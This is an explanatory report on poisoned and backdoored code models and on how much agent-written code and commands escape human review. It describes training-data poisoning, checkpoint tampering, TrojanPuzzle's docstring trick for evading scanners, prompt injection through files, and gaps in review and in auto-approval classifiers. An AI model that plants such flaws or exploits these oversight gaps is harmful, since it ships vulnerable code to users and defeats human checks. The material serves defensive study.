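# Poisoned code suggestions when coding agents act without human review

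## What is a poisoned code suggestion, and how does it reach running software?

A poisoned code suggestion is insecure or malicious code that a language model produces because an attacker has tampered with the model, its training data, or the text it reads while working. For example, a programmer might be writing a function that encrypts messages with AES, a standard cipher. The function needs a "mode", the rule for handling a message longer than one block, and the programmer's editor suggests ECB. ECB encrypts each block separately, so identical blocks of the message become identical blocks of ciphertext, and anyone who intercepts the message can see the repetition. The editor would normally suggest CBC, a safer mode, first. It suggests ECB instead because someone planted files full of ECB calls in the public code used to train its model.

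The case comes from an experiment by Schuster, Song and colleagues in *You Autocomplete Me* (2020). They trained one completion model based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 2,800 popular Python repositories, and another on the same corpus plus crafted files, at least 800 for each insecure choice they wanted to promote. Then they inserted lines that choose an encryption mode into 1,500 files the models had not seen. The clean model ranked ECB, an insecure mode, first in 0% of them and the poisoned model in 100%, while the poisoned model's accuracy on other completions hardly changed. On Pythia, a completer with a different design, poisoning never made ECB the first suggestion, but it raised SSLv3, an obsolete and insecure connection protocol, from 0% to 39.5%.

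Code models also write insecure code with no attacker involved. *Security Concerns in Generative AI Coding Assistants* (Díaz Ferreyra, Gurupathi and colleagues, 2026) points out that public repositories contain plenty of weak code, and models trained on them reproduce it. Two of the three real programs that Schuster and colleagues used as case studies misused cryptography before anyone attacked them. A planted vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker deliberately caused a model to write. It can be identical to an accidental flaw, and usually only a comparison with a clean model shows that an attacker caused it.

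### Poison, triggers and payloads

A code model is a language model trained to write or edit code. In data poisoning, an attacker alters the model's training data to make it behave as the attacker wants. This behaviour is often a backdoor, which stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input. The harmful code or action that follows is called the payload.

Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, write a backdoor as a triple (τ, π, ρ). The map τ puts the trigger into an ordinary input x, the map π turns the proper output y into the one the attacker wants, and ρ is the fraction of the training set that the attacker treats this way. If D is the clean training set and S the chosen part of it, the poisoned examples are

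D_p = {(τ(x), π(y)) : (x, y) ∈ S},

and the model trains on D and D_p together. Two quantities then describe the resulting model f. The attack success rate is the probability that f(τ(x)) = π(y), meaning that the payload appears when the trigger does. The false-trigger rate is the probability that f(x) = π(y), meaning that the payload appears without it. An attacker wants the first high and the second close to zero, with the model otherwise as useful as before.

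In the ECB case, the trigger is any line where a programmer picks an encryption mode, so the attacker doesn't have to insert special text into the victim's code. Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) note in *Poison with Style* that such a backdoor is easier to notice because it activates for everyone who calls the encryption library. Schuster and colleagues also tried a narrower trigger, adding text that identifies a single project, such as a module name its files import. After training on the poisoned data, the GPT-2 model ranked ECB as its top suggestion in 49.5% of the target's files, but also in 22% of other people's. Tran and colleagues instead use the formatting style of the programmer's existing code as the trigger.

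Some attacks have no separate trigger phrase. In *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2024) took training examples that pair an English description with code, and replaced the code with an insecure equivalent while leaving the description unchanged. For example, changing two tokens in a snippet that opens a secure connection turns off the checks on the other side's certificate and host name. A model trained on enough such pairs can write the insecure version whenever someone asks for that kind of connection. Cotroneo and colleagues distinguish this from a backdoor, though a request for the function acts much like a trigger.

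### How a coding agent works

A completion tool only suggests text, whereas a coding agent is a code model that runs in a loop with tools and can read files, edit them, run commands and commit changes to a project's history. The model itself still only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, assembles the model's input (its context) and carries out its tool calls. A tool call is a structured message that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as the shell tool and a command that lists a directory.

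Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in OpenAI's agent Codex. The harness first sends the model a prompt containing standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, a note on the working directory and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again with the longer prompt. This continues until the model returns a message for the user, and a single request can take hundreds of calls. In the notation of Syros and colleagues, the context after step k is

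c_{k+1} = c_k ⊕ (a_k, o_k),

where a_k is the model's action, o_k is the result and ⊕ means that the harness adds them to the end.

Bolin's example is a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model requests the file, the harness prints it, and the README's text becomes part of the next prompt, so whoever wrote the README has contributed to the model's input. The model's output can also affect more, because the harness often has the same privileges as the user. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation of another widely used agent, the agent can run any command the user could, including package managers and git, the standard program for recording and sharing changes to code.

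### Three entry points

An attacker can influence the code an agent suggests through public code collected for training, a published model, or content the agent reads at run time. Each route requires different capabilities from the attacker, and a success rate measured on one route does not apply to the others.

**Public code collected for training.** The attacker publishes poisoned files and waits for a model developer to collect them. Completion models of the time were trained on popular repositories, and Schuster and colleagues observed that 600 GitHub stars (the site's equivalent of "likes") put a Python project among the top 5,000. Attackers could buy stars from several online services. *Poisoning Programs by Un-Repairing Code* (Improta, 2024) describes the same route and a more direct one, in which the attacker posts a poisoned dataset for others to download. In both cases, the attacker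 doesn't control how the victim trains the model or how much clean data is mixed with the poisoned data. Mixing in clean data may protect a model less than one would expect. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the backdoor produced gibberish, not code.

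An attacker can tamper with a **checkpoint**, which is a saved copy of a model's weights, the numbers set by training. The attacker takes an openly available model, trains it further on poisoned examples and publishes the result. In the last step of the attack by Tran and colleagues, the attacker uploads the model to a hub such as Hugging Face and advertises it as secure. The attacker chooses the data, training method and poison rate, and can test the backdoor before release, but cannot choose who downloads the model or which harness they run. Downloaders can't easily check the model because, as Syros and colleagues point out, people cannot inspect weights the way they inspect source code, and no established procedure certifies a checkpoint as clean.

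Papers use the terms for these attacks differently. Syros and colleagues call their method data poisoning because the attacker fine-tunes a model on poisoned examples, but the victim receives the finished model. Schuster and colleagues distinguish poisoning the training data from tampering with the model directly, which they call "model poisoning". In one test of model poisoning on an existing program, the model's confidence in ECB rose from 3.8% to 100%. The attacker in that test had full control of the last round of training, so the result is weak evidence of what scattered bad repositories would achieve.

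**Content the agent reads at run time.** In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads while working, such as a source file, a web page or a tool's output, and the model follows them. The attacker only needs a way to get text into the context, not access to training, so this can happen even to a model that nobody has tampered with. An attack can also combine both routes, as when a backdoor planted in the weights produces a harmful tool call after the model reads a trigger in a file. Cleaning the file would leave that backdoor in place.

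The US standards institute NIST makes similar distinctions in its taxonomy of attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) lists poisoning, supply chain attacks and indirect prompt injection under separate names, according to an OECD summary.

### The early attacks on code completion

In the first attack on completion models, by Schuster and colleagues, the poisoned files contained the insecure call as ordinary code, so a static analyser, a program that scans source code for known bad patterns, could find them before training. Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *TrojanPuzzle*, confirmed this for one web vulnerability, where a single scanning rule caught every poisoned file. They then moved the poison into docstrings, the explanatory text inside Python files that such scanners usually skip. Their more elaborate attack, also called TrojanPuzzle, never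 shows the complete insecure call. It replaces a revealing word such as "render" with a random word, which it also puts into an import line elsewhere in the same example. After enough examples with different words, the model learns to copy the word from the import line into the call. Real programs of the targeted kind nearly always have "render" in that line, so the model copies it and completes the insecure call.

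With 160 poisoned files among 80,000, the plain attack made the model produce the payload at least once in ten suggestions for 41.88% of relevant prompts, compared with 41.25% for the docstring version and 20.42% for TrojanPuzzle. These are averages over four kinds of vulnerability on a model of 350 million parameters, which is very small by present standards. For one of the four, a flaw that lets outsiders read files they should not, even the clean model wrote the insecure code at least once in ten suggestions for 12.5% of prompts. According to Tran and colleagues, later work used stronger language models to disguise the payload itself from static analysers.

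All of this work assumed a programmer at the keyboard. Schuster and colleagues wrote that the damage occurs "if the programmer accepts the suggestion", and they chose payloads that would look plausible at that moment. Aghakhani and colleagues assumed a victim who trusts suggestions "with little vetting". Their scoring also reflects this setting, because one bad suggestion in ten matters most when someone is choosing from a list. When an agent writes a single version straight into a file, the success rate of a single attempt is more informative.

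### From the model's output to a public repository

Several steps separate the model's output from a vulnerable product, and attack success rates measure only how often the model emits the payload. When ECB appears in an editor's list of suggestions, no program has changed yet.

In a completion tool, the programmer then accepts the line or keeps typing, and that decision is the first human check. An agent makes the edit through a tool call, and the harness's permission settings determine whether anyone sees it beforehand. According to Anthropic, the agent in Claude Code's Manual mode asks before it edits a file or runs a shell command. In Auto mode, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones. Current versions start in Auto mode in the terminal and in the VS Code editor. Writing a weak cipher mode into a source file is the same kind of action as any other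 edit, so a classifier that looks for risky actions may well let it through.

The code is then run, which programmers used to do themselves after at least glancing at the surrounding lines. An agent told to fix failing tests runs them, reads the errors, edits the files and runs the tests again. Such tests do little to catch this sort of payload, because ECB encrypts and decrypts correctly, so a test that checks whether a message survives the round trip will pass. In the workflow described in Anthropic's *Getting started with loops*, the user checks the code manually only after the agent returns something that appears to work. The guide recommends writing those checks down as instructions so that the agent can do more of them itself.

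Traditionally, someone other than the author read code before it was deployed, or put into real use. In 2020, Schuster and colleagues described it as common practice to tie every line of production code to a particular developer's commit and put it through code review. This usually happens through a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before it is merged into the project. An agent can now write the commit, and the reviewer may also be a model. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) describes pipelines in which one family of models writes, reviews and tests the code, and warns that anything these roles share, including training data, is also a shared target. According to Cotroneo and colleagues, a flaw that gets past this stage is hard to find later because it sits among large amounts of sound code that developers already trust. Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2025)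 observe in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* that one manipulated completion system can put vulnerabilities into many programs.

The last step is publication. If the project is open source, the planted line goes into a public repository, where the next model developer may collect it as training data. Schuster and colleagues described selecting repositories by stars, which measures popularity and doesn't involve reading the code. If collected, the line would be in the training data just as the attacker's original files were, without any further action by the attacker. The early code completion experiments did not test whether enough planted code would be collected this way to affect a later model.

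## Do people notice poisoned code when they look at it?

An agent that commits a planted flaw without review does extra damage at that step only if a reviewer would have caught the flaw. Researchers have tested whether people catch such flaws in two kinds of experiment. In the first, they gave people an assistant that had been tampered with and checked what they submitted, and people missed most of the planted flaws. In the second, they hid flaws in a code change and asked developers to review it, and the results depended heavily on the flaw and on what the reviewers were looking for.

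### Developers using a tampered assistant

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee et al., 2023) reports the closest test of this question with a poisoned code model. The researchers trained CodeGen, an open model with 6.1 billion parameters, on insecure examples using the TrojanPuzzle method, and built it into a VS Code extension. Thirty professional developers from three companies, with an average of ten years' experience, did three short Python tasks. Ten had a generation tool that wrote code from an English description, ten had a completion tool that continued what they typed, and ten had no AI tool. The researchers did not tell the participants that the model was poisoned.

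The first task was to encrypt users' social security numbers, and the model suggested ECB mode and a fixed key written into the source code. For the second, a database query, it suggested inserting the user's text directly into the command. This allows SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of SQL, the database language, and the database executes it. For the third, a domain name lookup, the suggested code let an attacker add system commands.

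The table gives the share of developers whose code had each flaw, with the share who took it from the poisoned suggestion in brackets.

| Flaw | Generation tool | Completion tool | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| ECB mode | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| SQL injection | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| Command injection | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

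Nine of the ten developers without an AI tool also wrote the SQL flaw, so the poison did not increase the number of vulnerable programs on that task. The poison made a large difference to the choice of encryption mode, where only one of the nine unaided developers who finished the task chose ECB. With ten people in a group, one developer changes a figure by ten percentage points, but the overall difference between the groups was statistically significant.

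The completion group did better mainly because its members began by searching the web. When they pasted in a whole snippet, the tool never made a suggestion, so the lower figures aren't evidence that they were better at noticing bad code. A coding agent is more like the generation tool, since it writes the first draft of the code.

In interviews afterwards, developers in the generation group said they had mostly looked at the logic of the code. Four were not confident that they understood it, and had pasted it in and checked that it did what the task required. One security specialist with the completion tool had already chosen the safer CBC mode, but he accepted ECB when the tool offered it while he was fixing an unrelated error. None of the eight security specialists who had a poisoned tool ended up with a secure key, although some were unfamiliar with how programmers misuse cryptography.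 One developer rejected two of the three suggestions, but his reason was that he doubted the tool's code would work.

In *Beware EviLLM*, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour with an attack that doesn't change the training data. In one version, the attacker gets into the victim's ChatGPT account and adds instructions to a settings page that the victim rarely opens. In the other, a malicious browser extension replaces the code when the victim copies it. The 21 participants were mostly graduate students with formal security training. They used ChatGPT to write a program that stores website comments in a database and another that encrypts and decrypts messages.

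Seven of the eight people in the settings version submitted both planted flaws, as did 10 of the 13 in the extension version. They had unlimited time, so haste can't fully explain this. Only two of the 21 reported anything odd. One remarked that the ChatGPT site was not using a secure connection, but submitted the vulnerable code anyway. The other submitted clean code, but thought the strange text was left over from the previous participant's clipboard. In the survey afterwards, 17 said they had definitely or probably considered that ChatGPT might make errors, while 13 said they had rarely or never considered that its output might be malicious.

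The extension result provides little evidence about whether people notice poisoned code when they read it, because ChatGPT displayed sound code and the flaw appeared only in the pasted copy. Even someone who read the answer carefully would have had to read the code again after pasting it to see the flaw. The settings version is a fairer test, but it had only eight participants. Ryu and colleagues also had no group using an untampered ChatGPT, and judging by the SQL figures from Oh and colleagues, some participants might have submitted flawed code anyway.

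### Confidence in code from ordinary assistants

Earlier work looked at assistants that nobody had attacked. The best-known study, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues at Stanford, 2022), gave five security-related tasks to 47 people, most of them students. The 33 who could use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model wrote less secure code than the control group on four of the five tasks. On the database task, 36% of them wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the control group. Yet on every task they rated their answers as more secure than the control group did. When the researchers combined all the tasks and accounted for people's backgrounds, the effect on security fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056).

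Other studies disagree about whether assistants make code less secure. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. Sandoval and colleagues found that Codex raised the rate of critical flaws by at most 10% among 58 students, and Asare and colleagues found that GitHub Copilot improved security on the harder of two problems. In the paper's own experiment, 44 professional developers did one Java task with Copilot and another without it. Copilot made no significant difference to security, and nobody produced a fully secure solution with or without it.

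The finding of overconfidence has held up better, though it may have little to do with AI. The researchers told the 44 developers in advance that they would assess security. When asked to open a secure connection to a server, all 44 still left out the check that the server's certificate matches its host name, and only four said afterwards that their solution was insecure. Copilot had no significant effect on these self-assessments. Developers who can't see this flaw in their own code are unlikely to notice it in code that a model suggests.

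### What reviewers find

A reviewer's job is to look for problems in someone else's code, whereas someone writing code wants to finish the task. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them working in software, to review a Java change to a system for managing employees' vacations. Of the 80 who received a version with a textbook SQL injection flaw, 52 found it. The other 66 received a version that failed to reject negative numbers, which a user could exploit, and 14 found that flaw. Both flaws come from trusting unchecked input, but the SQL flaw looks familiar, while a reviewer has to work out what a negative number would do.

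Braz and colleagues then told everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and let those who had missed it look again. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL flaw, 13 now found it. Only seven of the 52 who had missed the negative-number flaw did. Many of those who missed the SQL flaw could therefore recognise it once they were thinking about security, but most of those who missed the negative-number flaw couldn't find it even when they knew something was there.

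A second experiment, *Less is More* (2022), used a flaw much closer to ECB. The change under review protected passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break quickly, and wrote sensitive user information to a log. Of 33 reviewers given no special instructions, seven found the MD5 flaw and one found the logging flaw. Of another 41 who were told to look for security problems, 25 found the MD5 flaw and 19 found the logging flaw. Adding a checklist made no further difference.

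Instructions can't give reviewers knowledge they lack. Some reviewers in *Less is More* did not know that MD5 was weak, and one had judged it a good choice. In an online survey that Oh and colleagues ran alongside their experiment, only 44 of 238 people, most of them computer science students, could point to the vulnerable lines in a short piece of AES code. Over 80% of the respondents had reported some experience in computer security.

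### Why planted flaws look normal

The most obvious reason people miss poisoned code is that it works. Every program that the developers in the study by Oh and colleagues completed passed its functional tests, including the ones with planted flaws. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes returned correct code, sometimes code with a defect that made the checks fail, and sometimes code with a silent defect, meaning the checks still passed. Participants readily caught the defects that made the checks fail, but they often missed the silent ones while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not expose the problem, and others saw evidence of it and misread it. The study covered defects in general, but a planted vulnerability is silent in the same way because it shows only when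 someone attacks the program.

The code also looks like what other people write, so it will seem familiar to reviewers who compare it with code they have seen before. A missing host name check doesn't stand out when 44 out of 44 professionals leave it out, nor does a database query that nine out of ten developers would have written themselves. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 51% said it was difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

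An attacker can make the difference even smaller. Ryu and colleagues describe a function meant to strip semicolons from user input to block SQL injection. If it strips colons instead, the input stays dangerous, and a reader has to notice one wrong punctuation mark to catch the flaw. Unicode, the standard set of computer characters, also includes several that look almost exactly like a semicolon. A reader who knows all about SQL injection could still miss such a flaw.

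### What changes when nobody reads the code

These miss rates allow a rough estimate of what review was worth. Ghanem gives a formula for the chance that a flaw gets past both the writer and the checker. Let b(x) be the probability that the writer produces the flaw in situation x, and t(x) the probability that the checker then misses it. If the two are independent within each situation, the average chance of escape is

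P_esc = E[b] · E[t] + Cov(b, t),

where E is the average over situations and the covariance, Cov, is positive when the writer tends to produce flaws in the same places where the checker misses them. Without a checker, t is 1 everywhere and the chance of escape is just E[b].

For a single kind of flaw with a fixed miss rate t, removing the reviewer therefore multiplies the number of flaws that get through by 1/t. Reviewers without security instructions missed the MD5 flaw 26 times out of 33, so removing them would let through about 1.3 times as many. For the textbook SQL flaw, which 28 out of 80 missed, the factor is about 2.9. If reviewers would stop 19 out of 20 openly malicious commands, the factor would be 20. An attacker who knows this has a reason to plant the flaws that reviewers tend to miss, which makes the covariance positive.

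Reviewers on real projects may catch more subtle flaws than reviewers did in these experiments. Each participant worked alone on unfamiliar code with nothing at stake, whereas a real change may have several reviewers who know the system. If three reviewers each missed 79% of MD5 flaws independently, only about 49% of the flaws would get past all three. Their mistakes probably wouldn't be fully independent, though, because a flaw that requires specialist knowledge is hard for most reviewers to spot. The experiments may also overstate how well reviewers do in practice, since volunteers who know that researchers will examine their work have a reason to be careful.

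Some field evidence suggests that review is more effective than the laboratory figures indicate. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025), a study of commits to the top 1,000 GitHub repositories and of code changes linked to known vulnerabilities, describes people as "security gatekeepers" for AI-written changes. Defects introduced by AI lasted longer where review was shallow. This is a correlation, and projects with shallow review may differ in other ways, but it fits the finding that people catch more when they are looking for security problems.

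None of these experiments measured how often people catch an openly malicious command, such as one that deletes files or sends passwords to a stranger's server. People would probably catch more of these than weak cipher modes, because the harm is visible in the command and takes little specialist knowledge to recognise. But they would have to read the command, which may leave no trace in the code they review later. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of those who read most or all of their agent's code carefully said they often let some kind of action, such as a command or a file read, go ahead with little scrutiny. This was more common among people who knew of security incidents involving agents than among those who did not (70% against 43%). These are self-reports from a sample that was not meant to be representative, but they suggest that some people who review code carefully would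 let a harmful command through.

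## How much agent-written code is merged or run without human review?

A person can check a coding agent's work by reading the code before a project merges it and by approving commands before the harness runs them. On GitHub, most of the agent-written pull requests that projects merged in early 2026 had some human review, though often only from the developer who had asked for the change. Command approval looks like a much weaker check. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its agent approve 97% of the permission requests they see, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with these requests switched off.

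The two checks catch different attacks. Someone has to read the code to catch a weak cipher mode, but a command that uploads passwords can finish running before anyone opens a pull request.

### Review of pull requests on GitHub

The longest record comes from a Carnegie Mellon study, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026). It sampled 3,000 public repositories with at least ten stars and at least one pull request each from an agent and a person. The team retrieved the full history of 2,860 of them and identified agents from account names, branch names and commit metadata. In mid-2025, projects merged over half of agent pull requests without human review. By February 2026 they merged about 12% this way, close to the steady rate of about 14% for human pull requests. The share of repositories that merged every agent pull request without human review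 also fell, from 34% in May 2025 to 13%.

Among projects that skip review, 69% of agent pull requests that changed tests were merged without it, compared with 41% of those that reorganised existing code and 25% of bug fixes. The rates for human pull requests varied much less, from 8% to 14%. Developers and build servers run tests, so a malicious command hidden in one could do damage, even though tests may seem safe to leave unreviewed because they seldom reach users.

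Studies that use only data from 2025 find less human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 agent pull requests in repositories with at least 100 stars, of which 12,975 had a recorded review. Agents alone reviewed 7,625 of those, people alone reviewed 1,316, and both took part in 4,034. About 16% of all the agent pull requests therefore had a recorded review involving a person.

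Duma and colleagues had to count any pull request without comments as unreviewed, so maintainers may have read and merged some of the other 84% without commenting. Their count also includes pull requests that were never merged. Within the same repositories, people took part in 30.1% of agent pull requests and 30.8% of human ones, so the low overall figure depends a lot on which projects the agents were working in. About a quarter of people's comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human pull requests.

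### The developer who invoked the agent

Agarwal and colleagues also recorded who took part in each review. The table shows the average share across projects.

| People who examined the merged pull request | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

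The figure in the first row is higher than the 12% and 14% above because it covers the whole period and gives a small project the same weight as a busy one.

Whether agent-written code gets more or less independent review than human-written code depends on how the second row is counted. If the agent is the author, the developer who invoked it is a separate reviewer, and the last three rows all count as independent review. That gives 65.5% for agent pull requests, compared with 48% for human ones, where only the last two rows count. If the agent is a tool, the developer is the author checking their own work, and the agent figure drops to 25.4%, about half the human figure.

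For planted flaws, the second way of counting seems closer to the truth. The developer didn't write the code, so they read it fresh, but they want the task finished. The people who missed most of the planted flaws in the experiment by Oh and colleagues were in the same position. They had asked a tampered tool for code and mainly checked that it worked. A second person is at least reviewing the change to find problems.

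*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026), which also used data from 2025, has the same ambiguity. Among merged pull requests that people made with an agent and submitted themselves, 79% had no review or comment from anyone else, compared with 19.8% of those made without an agent in the same repositories. But when the agent's own account opened the pull request, only 83 of 4,751 merged without human feedback. Part of this difference probably arises because a developer's comments count as outside feedback if the agent's account opened the pull request, but not if the developer submitted the agent's work under their own name.

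Gao and colleagues found that people with no existing code in the project received the most feedback among human pull requests but the least among those made with an agent, where 11,817 of the 13,618 merged had no outside feedback. The counting doesn't obviously explain this pattern. Gao and colleagues suggest that the pull requests without outside feedback may have been easy tasks, but they did not test this.

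### High-volume accounts and thinner reviews

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) used a stricter definition of review, which required a formal review within eight weeks by a person other than the author. The study covered 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. In June 2026, 71.2% of merged pull requests with signs of AI use met this standard, compared with 78.8% of those without such signs. The median monthly gap over the study was 8.1 percentage points.

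The gap disappears when each repository is weighted by its number of regular contributors instead of its number of pull requests. With that weighting, the two rates in June were 78.1% and 78.2%. The lower overall rate therefore comes from repositories that merge a lot of AI-assisted work relative to their number of contributors. The comparison could also hide a real difference, because some tools leave no trace in the project's history and their output is counted in the group without signs of AI.

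Bodkin and colleagues separately analysed 42 very active accounts, each of which had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. The accounts apparently used automation, though nobody checked how much of it was AI. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024, but only 19.8% in June 2026. The fall was smaller in repositories that were active throughout the study, to a quarterly median of 40%. Based on the monthly counts, these accounts produced about 15% of all merged pull requests in June 2026, but about 39% of those that no second person had reviewed. An attacker who compromised the model behind one such account would face far less scrutiny than the project's average review rate suggests.

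Reviews can also become shallower and still be counted in these statistics. In early 2024, human reviewers left about four line-specific comments per thousand lines changed. By June 2026 they left 1.8 where there was no sign of AI and 1.4 where there was. This is only indirect evidence of less attention, because cleaner code would also attract fewer comments. But Agarwal and colleagues cite work by Yu and colleagues which found that individual reviewers approved more agent code, and commented on it less, over time. More agent pull requests could therefore be getting a review while each review involves less reading.

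### One company that doubled its output

Public repositories leave out most commercial software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the private records of a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer by using AI. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

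At the company He et al. studied, output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. They attribute only about a 1.46-fold increase to AI, after allowing for company-wide changes. Because the company also had more active developers, total pull requests grew 3.1-fold over the same period, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

The company coped mainly by shifting review from humans to AI. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that humans approved without a comment stayed at about half. Late in the study, the company began accepting some changes with only AI review and automatic approval.

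The amount of unreviewed code grew more than these percentages suggest. If 11% of pull requests had no human review in early 2025, and by the end of the year there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, 32% of them with no human review, then the number of unreviewed pull requests grew about ninefold. There were too many pull requests for the available reviewers, who do not seem to have held AI work to a lower standard. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and found that AI-authored ones were just as likely to get a human review.

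Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. This is fairly good evidence against a sudden rise in code that visibly breaks, but poor evidence about planted vulnerabilities. A program that encrypts with ECB works normally, and nobody reverts a change until they know it is bad. He et al. also caution that their measures miss security incidents and defects that take longer to appear.

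Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, searched public projects for later changes that repaired a specific merged pull request within 30 days, using people and a language model to confirm each match. Among pull requests merged by late May 2025, 3.68% of those from agents needed such a repair, compared with 2.34% of those from people. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests. The agent that made the original change also opened 69.6% of the repairs to agent code. If the original flaw came from a model an attacker had poisoned, that model could also be writing the fix.

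Some projects produce code faster than one person could read it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the port took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude, Anthropic's model. Reading that many lines in 11 days would mean reading one every 1.8 seconds without sleeping, so the engineer must have supervised the port without checking every line.

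### Approving commands

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by Anthropic's engineers, reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. A later figure for the approval rate is 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless, and users do reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Better evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked with the agent on coding tasks. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

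This is surprisingly low, since an openly dangerous command should be easier to spot than a weak password algorithm, and 7 of 33 reviewers without security instructions (21%) found the MD5 flaw in *Less is More*. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and might have been more careful if their own files had been at risk. On the other hand, knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it published the result to support making automatic approval the default.

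Taken at face value, the result means asking for permission adds little protection for users like these. If people approve 86.4% of dangerous commands, removing the requests would let through about 16% more of them. Late in a long session, the increase would be about 5%. A user who reads every command carefully would lose much more protection.

Many users had already turned off some or all permission requests. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Some of these rules cover any Python or Node program, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point bypassed permissions altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

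In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, but enterprise customers still had to turn it on. The mode's classifier, which replaces the user's approval, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where the agent went beyond what the user wanted, it missed 17%. Anthropic's engineers wrote that the mode is a clear improvement on skipping permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

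Auto mode checks much less of the code itself. According to the engineers, the agent can edit files inside the project without sending the edits to the classifier, partly because people can review them later through version control. A vulnerability planted in a source file would therefore skip this check. Whether anyone sees it depends on the review before merging. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people no longer reviewed about a third of pull requests.

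Long sessions make both checks harder. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now average 20 hours a week with the tool, and it promotes auto mode for tasks that run for hours. One customer, the self-driving company Nuro, leaves research agents working overnight and gets finished pull requests in the morning. An engineer who opens one sees the proposed code changes but has had no chance to stop a command that ran overnight.

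### What happens in private code

Nobody outside a company can measure how much of its private code goes unread. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each say AI writes at least 75% of their new code, but none publishes a measure of how well its staff understand it. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". His colleagues working on other systems may read much more.

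The company that He and colleagues studied is a useful exception, but it gave developers unlimited access to AI tools and set a public target for output. A bank or a hospital supplier might require a human to review every change, while a firm with two programmers might have no review and may never have had any. Public data cannot show which is more typical.

Studies of pull requests also miss code that was never submitted in one. A developer working alone can commit an agent's changes directly, and someone who can't program may put an application online without reading its code. Even in open-source projects, these studies can miss some review, because developers can discuss a change in a meeting or a chat that GitHub doesn't record.

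Commands are even harder for outsiders to study, because a repository's history contains the changes an agent committed but usually not the commands it ran or whether anyone approved them. The vendor may have those records, but the approval figures here all come from a single vendor describing its own product. Comparable figures for other agents would show whether people approve commands as readily when the requests look different or come less often.

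## What changes when an agent runs the code it writes?

When a coding agent runs what it writes, harmful code can act within seconds, often on the developer's machine and with the developer's access. A poisoned suggestion in an editor does nothing until someone accepts and runs it. Immediate execution matters most for payloads that act as soon as they run, such as a command that copies passwords. It makes little difference for many other planted flaws, such as a weak cipher mode, which help an attacker only once people use the finished program with real data.

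### What an agent's command can reach

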